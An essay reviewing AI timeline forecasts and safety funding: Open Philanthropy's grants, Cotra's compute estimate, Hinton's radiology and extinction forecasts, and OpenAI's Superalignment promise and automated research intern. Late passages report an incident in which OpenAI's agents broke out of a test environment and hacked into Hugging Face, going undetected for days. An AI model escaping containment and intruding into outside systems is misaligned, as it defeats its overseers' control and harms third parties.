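The calculation does not address the main weakness of Karnofsky's reply, which was its reliance on expert judgement. Simon and Minsky also had impressive programs and saw no obstacle that would take decades to overcome. Karnofsky admitted that he might well have believed them, so he needed a reason to trust his own judgement this time. His best defence was that he claimed so little, since a funder who had given Simon's forecast a 10 percent chance in 1960 would have had nothing to retract in 1980.

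There is some evidence that experts' forecasting errors no longer all go in the same direction. Levermore (2023) compared progress with the dates that AI researchers had given for specific milestones in 2016. AI had advanced faster than they expected in writing text and code, and more slowly in playing games and robotics.

### From $250,000 to a billion dollars a year

At first there were few people to fund. Open Philanthropy paid mainly for training and new research centres, and gave grantees a lot of freedom, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. One early grant, of $250,000 in 2019, went to a student side project to prepare software engineers for safety careers. The first cohort had five fellows. The programme, now called MATS, takes around 100 scholars at a time and reports that more than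 80 percent of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security.

The large sums came much later. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gives the broader figures below, and the chief executive's letter gives those for technical safety.

| Year | Technical safety, security and field-building | Technical safety alone |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million | $46 million |
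| 2025 | $351 million | $157 million |
| 2026 | More than $1 billion expected, including $352 million committed in August | No separate figure |

The largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research led by Geoffrey Irving. Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of AI systems that may be working against their developers, is to receive more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI, which measures and forecasts AI progress, is to get $68 million over three years. Coefficient Giving also approved $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman start an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on safety. It approved the grant 12 days after the first conversation.

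*AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a 2026 digest of rough estimates, puts Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants for 2025 at $400 million, nearly three quarters of all the giving it lists. The next largest philanthropic funder was Longview Philanthropy, with $60 million. The digest's forecasts for 2026 are $350 million from Longview and $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, which listed no such grants in 2025. Among smaller funds, the Long-Term Future Fund was often a project's first backer. It made more than 820 grants between 2017 and its closure, but EA Funds puts their total at just under $35 million, a tenth of what Coefficient Giving committed in one month.

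Forecasts are again one of the stated reasons for the growth. The first reason given by the head of Coefficient Giving's AI safety and biosecurity grants is that many experts, and the organisation itself, now expect transformative AI sooner, perhaps within a few years. Last year the organisation set up a team to plan for that possibility. In the same post, the grants head also cites a coming wave of money from other donors, which safety groups need to be ready for, and adds that most of the work would be worth doing on long timelines too. In a letter, the chief executive also attributes the 2025 growth to better models, which had made useful safety experiments easier to run. Shorter timelines clearly added urgency, but nobody can say how much of the increase they account for.

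### Cotra's estimate

Between the 10 percent claim and the billion-dollar year, Open Philanthropy's best-known forecast was a report that Ajeya Cotra, one of its researchers, circulated in 2020. Cotra asked how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI and when someone would be able to afford it. Nobody knew the first quantity, so she used several comparisons, mostly from biology, and took a weighted average:

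| Comparison | Operations needed with 2020 methods (median) |
|---|---|
| What one human brain performs while growing up | $10^{28}$ |
| Training a brain-sized network on tasks that take seconds | $10^{31}$ |
| Training a network with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | $3 \times 10^{33}$ |
| Training a brain-sized network on tasks that take hours or days | $3 \times 10^{34}$ |
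| Training a brain-sized network on tasks that take up to years | $10^{38}$ |
| What all animal brains performed over the course of evolution | $10^{41}$ |

Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of the time, had taken about $10^{23}$ operations. Cotra then projected how fast companies would increase their spending, computing would get cheaper, and better algorithms would reduce the number of operations needed. Her median was about 2050, with a 15 percent chance by 2036.

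In 2022, before ChatGPT appeared, she moved the median to 2040 and raised the chance by 2036 to 35 percent, mainly because she now required less of the system. She had been picturing one that could do nearly everything a remote worker can, including science. Now she thought automating most of AI research would be enough, because the resulting systems would speed up everything after that. If people would have needed ten more years to build an AI scientist, AI researchers working ten times as fast could do it in one. AI research also gives quick feedback, so a system could learn it from shorter and cheaper tasks.

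The blogger Scott Alexander reviewed the original forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* and found that most of it had held up. Cotra had expected AI to improve mainly through larger training runs, and her estimate of how much companies would spend was close. But she badly underestimated progress in algorithms, assuming that they would become about 30 percent more efficient each year, when the research group Epoch later measured about 200 percent. Her main source was a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 program had halved every 16 months. She assumed even slower progress for transformative AI, since researchers can't directly optimise for a system that nobody has built. She also wrote that she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

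In a simple calculation, Cotra's lower growth rate adds about ten years to the wait. If effective computing power, meaning computation adjusted for better algorithms, has to grow by a factor of $G$ and multiplies by $g$ every year, the wait is $\log G / \log g$ years. If $G$ is a trillion, roughly the gap between GPT-3 and the middle of Cotra's table, the wait from 2020 is about 22 years at her growth rate of 3.6 times a year and about 12 years at the measured rate of 10.7 times. Her own median was later than the first figure's date of about 2042, partly because she expected spending to slow down eventually. When another analyst put the measured rates into an updated version of the model, it gave 2030.

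Alexander reasonably concludes that one wrong number can ruin a careful forecast. But Cotra was also open about her weakest assumption, so other people could find and correct the error, which they could not do with the private list of 2016.

### Yudkowsky's charge

Yudkowsky had rejected Cotra's method at the time. He argued that nobody could date AI by comparing it with brains and said that, if pressed, he thought her dates were too late. In December 2025 he made a broader accusation in a forum post, *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*. He believed that before ChatGPT, Open Philanthropy and the wider effective altruism movement, to which many of its staff belonged, had thought that AGI was probably at least 30 years away and that the chance of AI ruining humanity was below 10 percent. As evidence of the second belief, he cited a report by Joe Carlsmith of Open Philanthropy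 that put the chance at about 5 percent. He said these beliefs had controlled funding and that the organisation had promoted them at the expense of saner ones.

As evidence, he recalled staff telling him in person that the two reports represented the outlook that would determine whether his institute got money. He asked people to prove him wrong by showing that those with shorter timelines or darker expectations had controlled substantial funding, or that Open Philanthropy had put its reputation behind them. Showing that it tolerated dissent would not be enough. He also refused to accept a public concession of a 10 percent chance by 2036, which he likened to a well-dressed passenger on a sinking ship calmly announcing a 10 percent chance that it would sink within the week. In 2016, Karnofsky had used almost the same odds to argue for urgency.

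Toby Ord, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, responded to the claim that the Oxford part of the movement thought AGI was 30 years off. In 2017 he had asked well-known colleagues there to draw curves showing when they expected AGI, without seeing each other's. The eight median dates were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. The median of the group was 2034, which was also Ord's own date. This is strong evidence against the claim, but these researchers did not approve Open Philanthropy's grants, and they had not published the curves.

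Others defended the grants themselves. One commenter said that Cotra's was the only one of the organisation's main timeline reports with a median about 30 years away. A second report had pointed to later dates, and a third, published soon after ChatGPT, to much earlier ones. The same commenter doubted that such beliefs had made much difference to grants for technical research, because people nearly always prefer to work on scenarios where AGI arrives early or the risk is high, which are easier to influence. Another commenter said that most of the safety money had gone to work aimed at those scenarios, and that many staff had expected AGI in less than 30 years anyway. This is the approach Cotton-Barratt argued for in 2015. If the grants did follow it, Yudkowsky was wrong to focus on the median date.

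Yudkowsky replied that applicants tell funders what they want to hear, and that a foundation that thinks early AI is very unlikely tends to fund papers that do more harm than good.

Muehlhauser, by then a senior grantmaker, had already written about the risk under his forum name, lukeprog. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, he said that there was no single institutional view and that his own view since 2010 had been much grimmer than the one Yudkowsky attributed to the movement. In late 2022, Karnofsky also wrote that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover below 10 percent. At least some people with influence over the money therefore rejected the second belief.

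### What a late forecast costs

Yudkowsky was largely right about the public message. In *AI Timelines* (2021), Karnofsky gave transformative AI about a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2060, ten years later than Cotra's median. A participant in the 2025 discussion recalled a private event in 2018 at which people close to Open Philanthropy took short timelines seriously but insisted on secrecy. They feared that talking openly would draw others into building AI without making them careful. If the recollection is accurate, some people in the funder's circle held more urgent views that the public did not hear. Open Philanthropy told readers that staff and grantees often disagreed, but readers could more easily cite a published report with a median of 2050 than views that had not been published.

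Whether long timelines controlled the grants is much harder to establish. Yudkowsky was relying on remembered conversations, and he had an interest in the matter because his institute had been seeking the money. The people who replied also relied on memory, and several had been close to the decisions they were defending. Grant files could settle the question if they showed officers rejecting a proposal because AGI was too far away or approving one because it might be near. The grants alone are weak evidence. For example, a funder could have made the 2017 grant to OpenAI either to influence a company that might soon build AGI or to build a relationship over decades.

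A late median could have affected how much Open Philanthropy spent, even if it did not affect which projects it chose. A foundation that wanted in 2020 to spend a fixed sum evenly before the median date would have spent more than twice as much each year with Ord's median of 2034 as with Cotra's of 2050. Open Philanthropy did not follow such a simple rule, and for years it was short of people to fund. But its leaders have since said that they expected too little progress. Alexander Berger, the chief executive, wrote in the 2026 letter that people with short timelines had predicted events much more accurately than he had, and that for several years he had half expected progress to slow down. The head of its AI grants says that those people look "increasingly correct".

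Most discussion of failed AI forecasts is about predicted dates that were too early, which damaged a field's credibility and sometimes its funding. When a forecast is too late, people lose time to prepare, and more money later can't fully make up for it. New organisations need years to hire and to learn what works, as the growth of MATS from five fellows shows. In 2026 Coefficient Giving had more money to give than it could place, and named its staff's time as the main limit on doing more.

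## Geoffrey Hinton on radiologists and on extinction

Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, did much of the early work on deep learning and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for it. By his own account, he has misjudged the pace of AI in both directions. In 2016 he expected machines to outdo radiologists at interpreting medical scans sooner than they did. In 2023 he concluded that human-level AI would arrive sooner than he had thought, and he began to warn publicly that it might wipe people out. Critics of this warning often cite his forecast about radiologists.

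### Five years, or perhaps ten

At a Toronto conference called Machine Learning and the Market for Intelligence in November 2016, Hinton compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has already run off the edge of the cliff. He then said, "People should stop training radiologists now", as quoted by the data science podcast Data Skeptic. He thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists in five years, but added that "it might be ten years". He gave the same range in a magazine interview quoted in a post on AuntMinnie, a website for radiologists. He had also made the forecast at a hospital, where it "did not go down too well".

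The economist Joshua Gans, who was at the conference, recalls that Hinton shared the stage with two other leading AI researchers, Richard Sutton and Yoshua Bengio, and that nobody challenged him. Gans rightly separates Hinton's prediction from his advice. The advice could be bad even if software could read scans better than doctors, because it also assumed that reading scans was most of the job, that hospitals would be free to hand that work to software, and that they would not want many more scans.

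The five-year date passed in November 2021 and the ten-year date in November 2026. A commenter in the forum discussion *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?* proposed judging the ten-year forecast by whether deep learning could completely replace radiologists, leaving aside any legal requirement for a trained doctor. People who retell the forecast often omit the ten-year date and make the claim stronger. For example, the Chinese news site iFeng quotes Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, as saying that Hinton had predicted radiologists would be completely replaced within five years.

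### More posts, higher pay

Hospitals did not take the advice. American training programmes offered a record 1,208 radiology posts in 2025, 4 percent more than the year before, and vacancy rates were at an all-time high, according to *AI isn't replacing radiologists* by Deena Mousa, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy. Radiologists earned $520,000 on average, 48 percent more than in 2015. Consumer prices rose by more than a third over that decade, so the real increase was closer to 9 percent, but pay should have fallen if the profession were dying. Dans (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton Could Perhaps Be Right About AI… but Wrong About Radiologists*, reports that demand for radiologists has grown 26 percent since the forecast.

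One popular piece of evidence on Hinton's forecast is about radiologic technologists, who operate the scanners, not radiologists. *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (O'Donnell and Jones, 2026) reports that the San Francisco Bay Area has about 600 fewer technologists than a labour market of its size would normally have. Hinton had said nothing about technologists, and there could be a shortage of them even if software read every image.

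The software did get good at reading images, at least in tests. In 2017, a year after the forecast, a model called CheXNet, trained on more than 100,000 chest X-rays, detected pneumonia more accurately than a panel of radiologists. American regulators have since cleared more than 700 AI models for radiology. Radiologists use AI to decide which scans to look at first, to sharpen images and to help summarise reports, according to CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study*. Mousa estimates that 48 percent of radiologists use AI, while Dans says that nearly all use it daily. The surveys may have counted different things as AI.

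Models that did well on tests did not reliably do well in hospitals. Models trained on standard image collections lose up to 20 percentage points of accuracy when another hospital uses them. And radiologists spend only 36 percent of their time interpreting images. They also talk to patients and other doctors, teach, and perform procedures such as blocking a blood vessel while watching it on a scan.

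That 36 percent limits how many jobs better software can remove. If AI halves the time spent on reading, it saves 18 percent of a radiologist's day, and a 22 percent rise in scans uses up the saving. Even if AI did all the reading, hospitals would need as many radiologists as before once they did 56 percent more scans, assuming the other work grows in proportion. Cheaper and faster reading also encourages doctors to order more scans.

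Regulation also accounts for some of the gap. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, has said that AI could replace "a great deal of radiologists" now. AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk* argues that AI is not ready to do so in any meaningful way, but it reports that some health executives see regulation as the main obstacle. The technology is still improving. In September 2026 Alibaba published a general-purpose medical imaging model in the journal Science, according to the Chinese portal Sina. Hinton's advice was plainly wrong, but his prediction about reading images came true on some tests and remains in dispute for ordinary hospital work.

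### Hinton's account of the error

In May 2025 Hinton told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* adds that he thought he was wrong about the timing but not the direction. He now expected AI to make radiologists "a whole lot more efficient", as quoted in The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* reports that he elsewhere estimated he had been too early by about a factor of three. That would move his five-year forecast to 2031 and his ten-year forecast to 2046.

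Hinton has also said that he did not fully understand what radiologists do, and that demand for health care grows as it becomes cheaper to provide. This explanation is better than the one about timing and partly contradicts it. If demand keeps growing, waiting three times as long won't make the forecast about the profession come true. Saying that he meant only image analysis doesn't justify his advice to stop training radiologists either, since nobody would close a training programme because software had taken over a third of the work.

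The advice to stop training radiologists could have done real harm. If American programmes offered 1,000 posts a year, closing them for the whole decade would have left the country with 10,000 fewer radiologists trained or in training. Medical students choose a career of 30 years or more, so even a correct five-year forecast about one task would have been a poor reason to stop.

### The change of mind in 2023

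Hinton left Google in May 2023, after a decade there, so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. He told the New York Times that he had previously thought AI smarter than people was "30 to 50 years or even longer away" but no longer did. Two days later he gave a new range on Twitter of 5 to 20 years (2028 to 2043), "without much confidence".

Along with the new dates, Hinton argued that machines can share what they learn far faster than people can. Engineers can run thousands of identical copies of a neural network, give each one different data, and average the changes to their internal numbers, so that every copy gains what all of them learned. People have to pass on knowledge through speech and writing. Hinton also pointed out that the best chatbots had much more knowledge than any one person, with perhaps a hundredth as many connections as a human brain. He had assumed for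 decades that making networks more like brains would improve them, but he now suspected that their way of learning was already better than the brain's.

The argument supports the claim that machines can surpass people more strongly than it supports any date for when they will. Knowing many facts also differs from being able to plan or run a laboratory. But the argument explains why Hinton revised a belief he had held for most of his career, and unlike Moravec's forecasts, it does not rely on a trend in computing power.

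On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement with Hinton as the first listed signatory. It begins, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and places that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The hundreds of signatories also included Bengio, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei. The statement gives no date, probability or remedy, so people with very different timelines could sign it. Because it has no date, it also can't be refuted by a missed deadline, which was true of Wiener's warning as well.

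Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said the same day that his government was looking at the statement very carefully, and Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, read it out in her annual address that September. Hinton's influence on them is hard to measure because the statement came from a large group that included the heads of the main AI companies. Some of the funding also came before he spoke out. Britain announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI in April 2023, a week before news of his departure from Google.

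There is no evidence that anyone changed a budget because of Hinton's new range. His departure probably made his warning easier for reporters and politicians to take seriously, because it was unusual for a founder of the technology to leave a well-paid job to criticise it. That is a reason to listen to him about the danger, but it isn't evidence for the 5-to-20-year range.

### His current numbers

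In August 2025 Hinton still considered 5 to 20 years a reasonable bet, so the earliest and latest dates in his forecast were both two years later than before. In December 2024 he had told BBC radio that there was a 10 to 20 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity within three decades, up from his earlier estimate of 10 percent.

Hinton has little confidence in these percentages. He told CNN in August 2026 that such estimates amount to a "wild guess", as Scribner (2026) reports in *Enough predictions*. The next month he said that 10 percent seemed not unreasonable but that nobody knew how to produce a proper estimate. Reports also differ on which outcome the figure refers to. Scribner describes it as societal collapse, while iFeng describes it as the death of everyone.

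Hinton's most urgent deadline is for political action. On 16 September 2026, after briefing American senators in private, he warned that "one year maybe" was left to set limits on AI, according to Fourlis's HuffPost Greece article *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026). Of all his warnings, this one depends most on how fast he thinks AI is advancing.

### The critics' case

A week later Ezra Klein of the New York Times asked Huang about Hinton's 10 percent. Huang replied that it was "not grounded on science" and that a number does not become scientific because a scientist gives it. *Don't ship the product* (Dina, 2026) reports that he called the warning irresponsible and cited the advice about radiologists as a prediction that had proved wrong. He said of people who predict disaster in general, "Their track record is literally horrible." He also argued that such talk does harm by frightening young people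 away from college. Earlier that month, *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (Bolt, 2026) had used the radiology forecast to argue against what the conservative website Townhall called AI doomerism.

Huang's explanation of why the forecast failed weakens his own case. He distinguishes the tasks in a job from its purpose. Reading a scan is a task, while the purpose is to diagnose disease and care for patients, so he argues that a hospital that reads scans faster can treat more people and needs more doctors. In a podcast interview quoted by Glenn Lockwood, Huang said that computer vision had become "completely superhuman" and that the people who predicted this "were absolutely right". By his account, Hinton correctly predicted what the machines would be able to do but misjudged the effect on the labour market. The extinction warning is a claim about machines, so it doesn't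 depend on demand for scans, and the need for regulatory approval would not hold back a system that had escaped its owners' control.

Hinton's error about radiologists is still some reason to doubt his later timeline. He moved too quickly from a network's test results to its performance in a hospital, and a similar mistake could make AI look closer to overpowering people than it is. Multiplying his 2023 range of 5 to 20 years by his own factor of three gives 15 to 60 years, or 2038 to 2083, which includes his entire old estimate of 30 to 50 years. A listener who applied this correction would therefore undo most of the revision that prompted his warning.

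The radiology forecast alone is weak evidence for routinely shifting Hinton's predictions later. His other known error was in the opposite direction, since language models improved much faster than he had expected. Together, the two errors better justify widening his range than moving it later. He has also come to state his forecasts less confidently, going from "completely obvious" in 2016 to "without much confidence" in 2023.

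A rough calculation with invented inputs shows how far Hinton's error about radiologists should lower a listener's estimate of the danger. Suppose she thinks he is equally likely to be a sound judge of AI or a habitual exaggerator. She would put the danger at 10 percent if he is sound and 1 percent if he exaggerates, so she starts at 5.5 percent. If a sound judge would make such an error 30 percent of the time and an exaggerator 80 percent, the chance that Hinton is sound falls from 50 to 27 percent, and her estimate falls to about 3.5 percent. Other inputs would give a larger or smaller drop, but for her estimate to get close to zero, she would have to start out believing that the danger was negligible if Hinton was wrong about it.

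Huang also objects that the 10 percent isn't based on a model. He is correct, and Hinton agrees. The same objection applies to Huang, who called the end of humanity "complete nonsense" in Axios' *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist* (2026) without offering a calculation. Both men also have a stake in the dispute. Huang sells the chips that AI companies run on and says that alarm is hurting the industry, and Hinton's public role now depends largely on his warning.

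Hinton and Huang are closer on what to do than their exchange suggests, and Huang could support safety measures without accepting Hinton's odds. When Klein asked him about an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Huang said that laboratories should not release products they cannot control, that they should shut down if they cannot contain their experiments, and that outside auditors should check them.

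### Hinton's influence after the miss

The five years in Hinton's forecast about radiologists had already passed when he left Google in 2023, and radiologists were still at work. His warning about extinction still made the news that year. He won a Nobel Prize in 2024 for his research, which gave the warning more prestige but did not test how well he predicts timing.

Hinton was still in demand as a witness in September 2026, when Senator Bernie Sanders invited him to brief colleagues alongside Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and Ajeya Cotra. In his letter to senators, Sanders cited the Hugging Face incident and a post by an employee who had quit Anthropic over safety as the reasons for the meeting, according to Curi (2026), in *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm*. Sanders was already sponsoring legislation to pause AI development. The invitation therefore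 shows that Hinton kept his standing with a politician who agreed with him, but not that he changed anyone's mind.

Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that talks on a bipartisan AI safety bill had stalled by 29 September, and that it was unclear whether senators would introduce one before the November election. Huang had influence with the Trump administration. Hinton's radiology forecast gave him an easily understood example, but he also rejected Hinton's extinction warning on other grounds. Nobody has shown that an official who once took Hinton seriously stopped because hospitals kept hiring radiologists.

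## OpenAI's dates for superintelligence and automated research

Unlike Hinton, who gave his range of 5 to 20 years in May 2023, OpenAI's leaders had a company budget to redirect. Two months later, they published their own forecast and promised computing power with it. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), co-founder and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and head of alignment Jan Leike wrote that superintelligence seemed far off but "could arrive this decade". They warned that it might lead to human extinction and said that OpenAI had no way to control it.

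OpenAI announced a new team, Superalignment, that would try to solve the core technical problem in four years, by July 2027. The company would devote 20 percent of the computing power it had already secured to the problem.

"Could arrive" is a weak forecast because it includes no probability. Someone who gave superintelligence a 5 percent chance of arriving by 2030 could have agreed with it. Sutskever and Leike explained in a footnote that they were very unsure how fast the technology would develop, so they chose the harder target, superintelligence rather than AGI. Even a modest chance of early arrival can justify starting work immediately, as Cotton-Barratt argued in 2015.

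### An AI to do the alignment research

OpenAI's main alignment method in 2023 was to train systems on people's judgements, as with the simulated robot's backflip. This method stops working once people can't tell a good output from a bad one. Sutskever and Leike proposed building an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, then using vast amounts of computing power to multiply its work and align more capable systems step by step.

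This first automated researcher would need aligning. To train it, the team would use other AI systems to help people evaluate work too hard to judge unaided, and would study how models generalise from tasks people can check to tasks they can't. The team would then automate the search for bad behaviour and for signs of problems in the model's internals. Finally, it would train misaligned models to check whether its tests detected them.

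The forecast explains OpenAI's urgency. If superintelligence might arrive within six and a half years, a small field of human researchers has little time to solve alignment on its own, and machines that do the research could finish decades of work much sooner. But the idea of automating alignment research did not come from the forecast. According to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023), training AI to do this research was already one of the three pillars of Leike's previous team. The forecast more plausibly affected the deadline and the amount of computing power, which OpenAI announced in the same document.

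The plan also depended on the capability it was meant to guard against. A machine that can do alignment research as well as people can probably do other AI research too, and its owner may want to use it for that first. People would still have to judge whether its solutions worked. OpenAI set itself a high standard and would count the problem as solved only if the evidence convinced other machine learning and safety researchers. In an opinion piece that month, *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead*, the entrepreneur Liron Shapira drew the opposite conclusion from the same danger.

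### What happened to the 20 percent

When OpenAI announced the team, Leike wrote that "20% of compute is not a small amount." He resigned in May 2024, two days after Sutskever's departure. OpenAI then dissolved the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

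Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites six people familiar with the team's work who said it never received anything close to the promised share. OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter, and the team got an ordinary allocation. When it asked for extra chips between budgets, executives routinely refused. In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one, but it lacked the chips for its more ambitious ideas.

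The people who spoke to Kahn disagreed about when the trouble began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, who soon returned. Another said the team had been short of computing power from the start. Sutskever was apparently the only member with enough influence to get more, and he never came back to work after Altman's return.

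All of these sources were anonymous, and some may have had grievances. But OpenAI could have settled the matter by publishing its allocations, and it did not respond to Kahn. A later New Yorker investigation put the team's share at 1 to 2 percent, according to daily.dev's summary, *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*.

Whether OpenAI broke its promise depends partly on what it had promised. One of Kahn's sources said that the team never learned whether it would get 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent at first and most of the rest in the last year. The promise also covered only the computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's total doubled every year, a fifth of the 2023 capacity, available for all four years, would fall from 20 percent of the total in the first year to 2.5 percent in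 the fourth. If the team got only 5 percent a year, its share would fall to about 0.6 percent by the fourth year. OpenAI could therefore keep its promise and still give the problem a tiny share of its computing power as superintelligence approached.

In July 2024 five U.S. senators asked Altman whether OpenAI would honour the commitment and, if not, what share of its computing power went to safety research (U.S. Senate, 2024). Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied that OpenAI would allocate 20 percent to safety-related research over multiple years (NDTV, 2024). Altman added that this meant "safety efforts across the entire company". The reply did not include a figure for what OpenAI had delivered so far.

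Altman's reading has some support in the original announcement, where OpenAI said many teams would contribute. But OpenAI had promised the computing power for aligning superintelligence, and had described the safety of current products such as ChatGPT as separate, existing work. Treating the promise as one about safety in general lets the company count work it would have done anyway.

OpenAI's priorities changed along with the wording. After Leike resigned, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, emphasized testing models under development much more than theories about how to make future ones safe. In May 2026 the company declined to comment on its current approach to aligning AGI, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*.

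The forecast helped create a team and give its work prominence, but it did not protect the team's computing budget. No outsider could check the allocation, and nothing obliged executives to prioritise work on a danger that might be years away over products they could sell that quarter. The four years run until July 2027, so OpenAI still has time to supply the computing power, but the team that was supposed to be its main user no longer exists.

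### A research intern by September 2026

On 28 October 2025, Altman and Jakub Pachocki, Sutskever's successor as chief scientist, announced in a livestream that OpenAI aimed to build an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* reports that when Altman was asked when AGI would arrive, he said the term had become "hugely overloaded" and offered the 2028 goal instead.

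These were goals rather than predictions, and Altman later wrote that the company might completely fail to meet them. They are still easier to check than a date for AGI, although OpenAI had to decide what counted as an intern. Pachocki warned that the later system was "not to be confused with a human who researches AI", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*.

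On 6 September 2026, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had met the first goal, building a "research intern". By this it meant a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

The definition doesn't specify a success rate, and "under human direction" allows a lot of help. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, here mostly by writing and running code. Human interns need help too, so these interventions are compatible with the definition. OpenAI probably met its goal on time, but it both wrote the definition and judged whether it had met it.

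OpenAI's researchers had changed how they worked. In mid-August the company's agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of its research staff, up from less than one before June. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at list prices. Fewer people came to the office hours that some teams held to help colleagues fix their experiments, and one team stopped holding them.

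Running time is a poor measure of research, though. Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*, objects that the figure doesn't count discoveries or better models. The number of experiments per researcher also reached a record in August, but eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that OpenAI had also acquired far more computing power, so the agents may be only partly responsible. OpenAI expected overall progress to lag behind these measures because the tasks hardest to automate become the new bottlenecks. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output.

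### The November results

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published on 18 November, estimated how often the agents succeeded without help. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, their success rate rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent.

The averages cover kinds of work with very different success rates. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs for problems but only 25 percent at writing the code that runs finished models and serves them to users, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

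OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents. At the two success rates above, if monitoring made up 10 percent of the tasks and serving code the other 90 percent, agents would succeed 30 percent of the time. If the share of monitoring rose to 40 percent, they would succeed 47 percent of the time without having improved. Researchers who trust their agents more may also give them harder tasks of the same length, which could make the agents' improvement look smaller than it is. OpenAI's September data show researchers delegating more complex work over time, so easier tasks are unlikely to explain the whole increase.

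If the success rate on the two-to-four-hour tasks kept rising by a little over three percentage points a month, it would reach 100 percent in about March 2028, which is coincidentally the date of OpenAI's second goal. This extrapolation is not a forecast, because success rates usually rise more slowly as they approach 100 percent. Even a system that finished every such task would not be a researcher if people had to choose the tasks.

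The agents remain weakest at choosing them. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) recounts that OpenAI's staff, in interviews for the November report, criticised the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop". They credited people with the ideas sampled from the work on GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped to generate key insights about the first stage of training for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas. In a survey of 101 staff, the median respondent would have given up 40 percent of their team's headcount to keep access to the best agents for three months. The choice was hypothetical, but it suggests that researchers find the agents valuable despite their poor judgement.

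It is not yet known whether OpenAI will meet its 2028 goal. The company says it wants a system that advances both deep learning and alignment under human supervision. This revives its 2023 plan for an automated alignment researcher, but alignment research would now be one use of a system that also makes AI more capable. OpenAI cites the system's possible help with alignment as one reason to build it.

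### Safety work behind the new dates

With its 2023 forecast, OpenAI promised a share of its computing power to safety work. In his written summary of the October 2025 livestream, Altman listed five layers of safety, from giving AI good values to securing the systems around it, but reserved no computing power for them. He also wrote that OpenAI's nonprofit would commit $25 billion to curing disease and to "AI resilience", which includes technical safety, cybersecurity and economic effects. He did not say how much of the money would go to safety, or link the commitment to the 2028 date.

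By September 2026 OpenAI was more open about what it had not solved, writing that "we do not yet know how to safely get all the way" to aligned recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, much as I. J. Good had imagined. Sutskever and Leike's deadline for solving the core of the alignment problem was ten months away. OpenAI promised to slow or stop development when it could not make a system safe enough, and said the law should require companies to publicly track their progress toward self-improvement. It separately asked Congress for common rules on testing and independent assessment.

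The largest documented changes in OpenAI's safety work followed an accident, the Hugging Face incident of July 2026. OpenAI failed to detect the incident for several days, according to a letter from members of the U.S. House of Representatives. Afterward, the company paused one form of training on its latest models for two weeks and used the time to tighten security and monitoring. Staff effort on safety and alignment rose 77 percent between January and September, a larger absolute increase than in any other research area. OpenAI attributed the increase to new hires, transfers and the aftermath of the incident.

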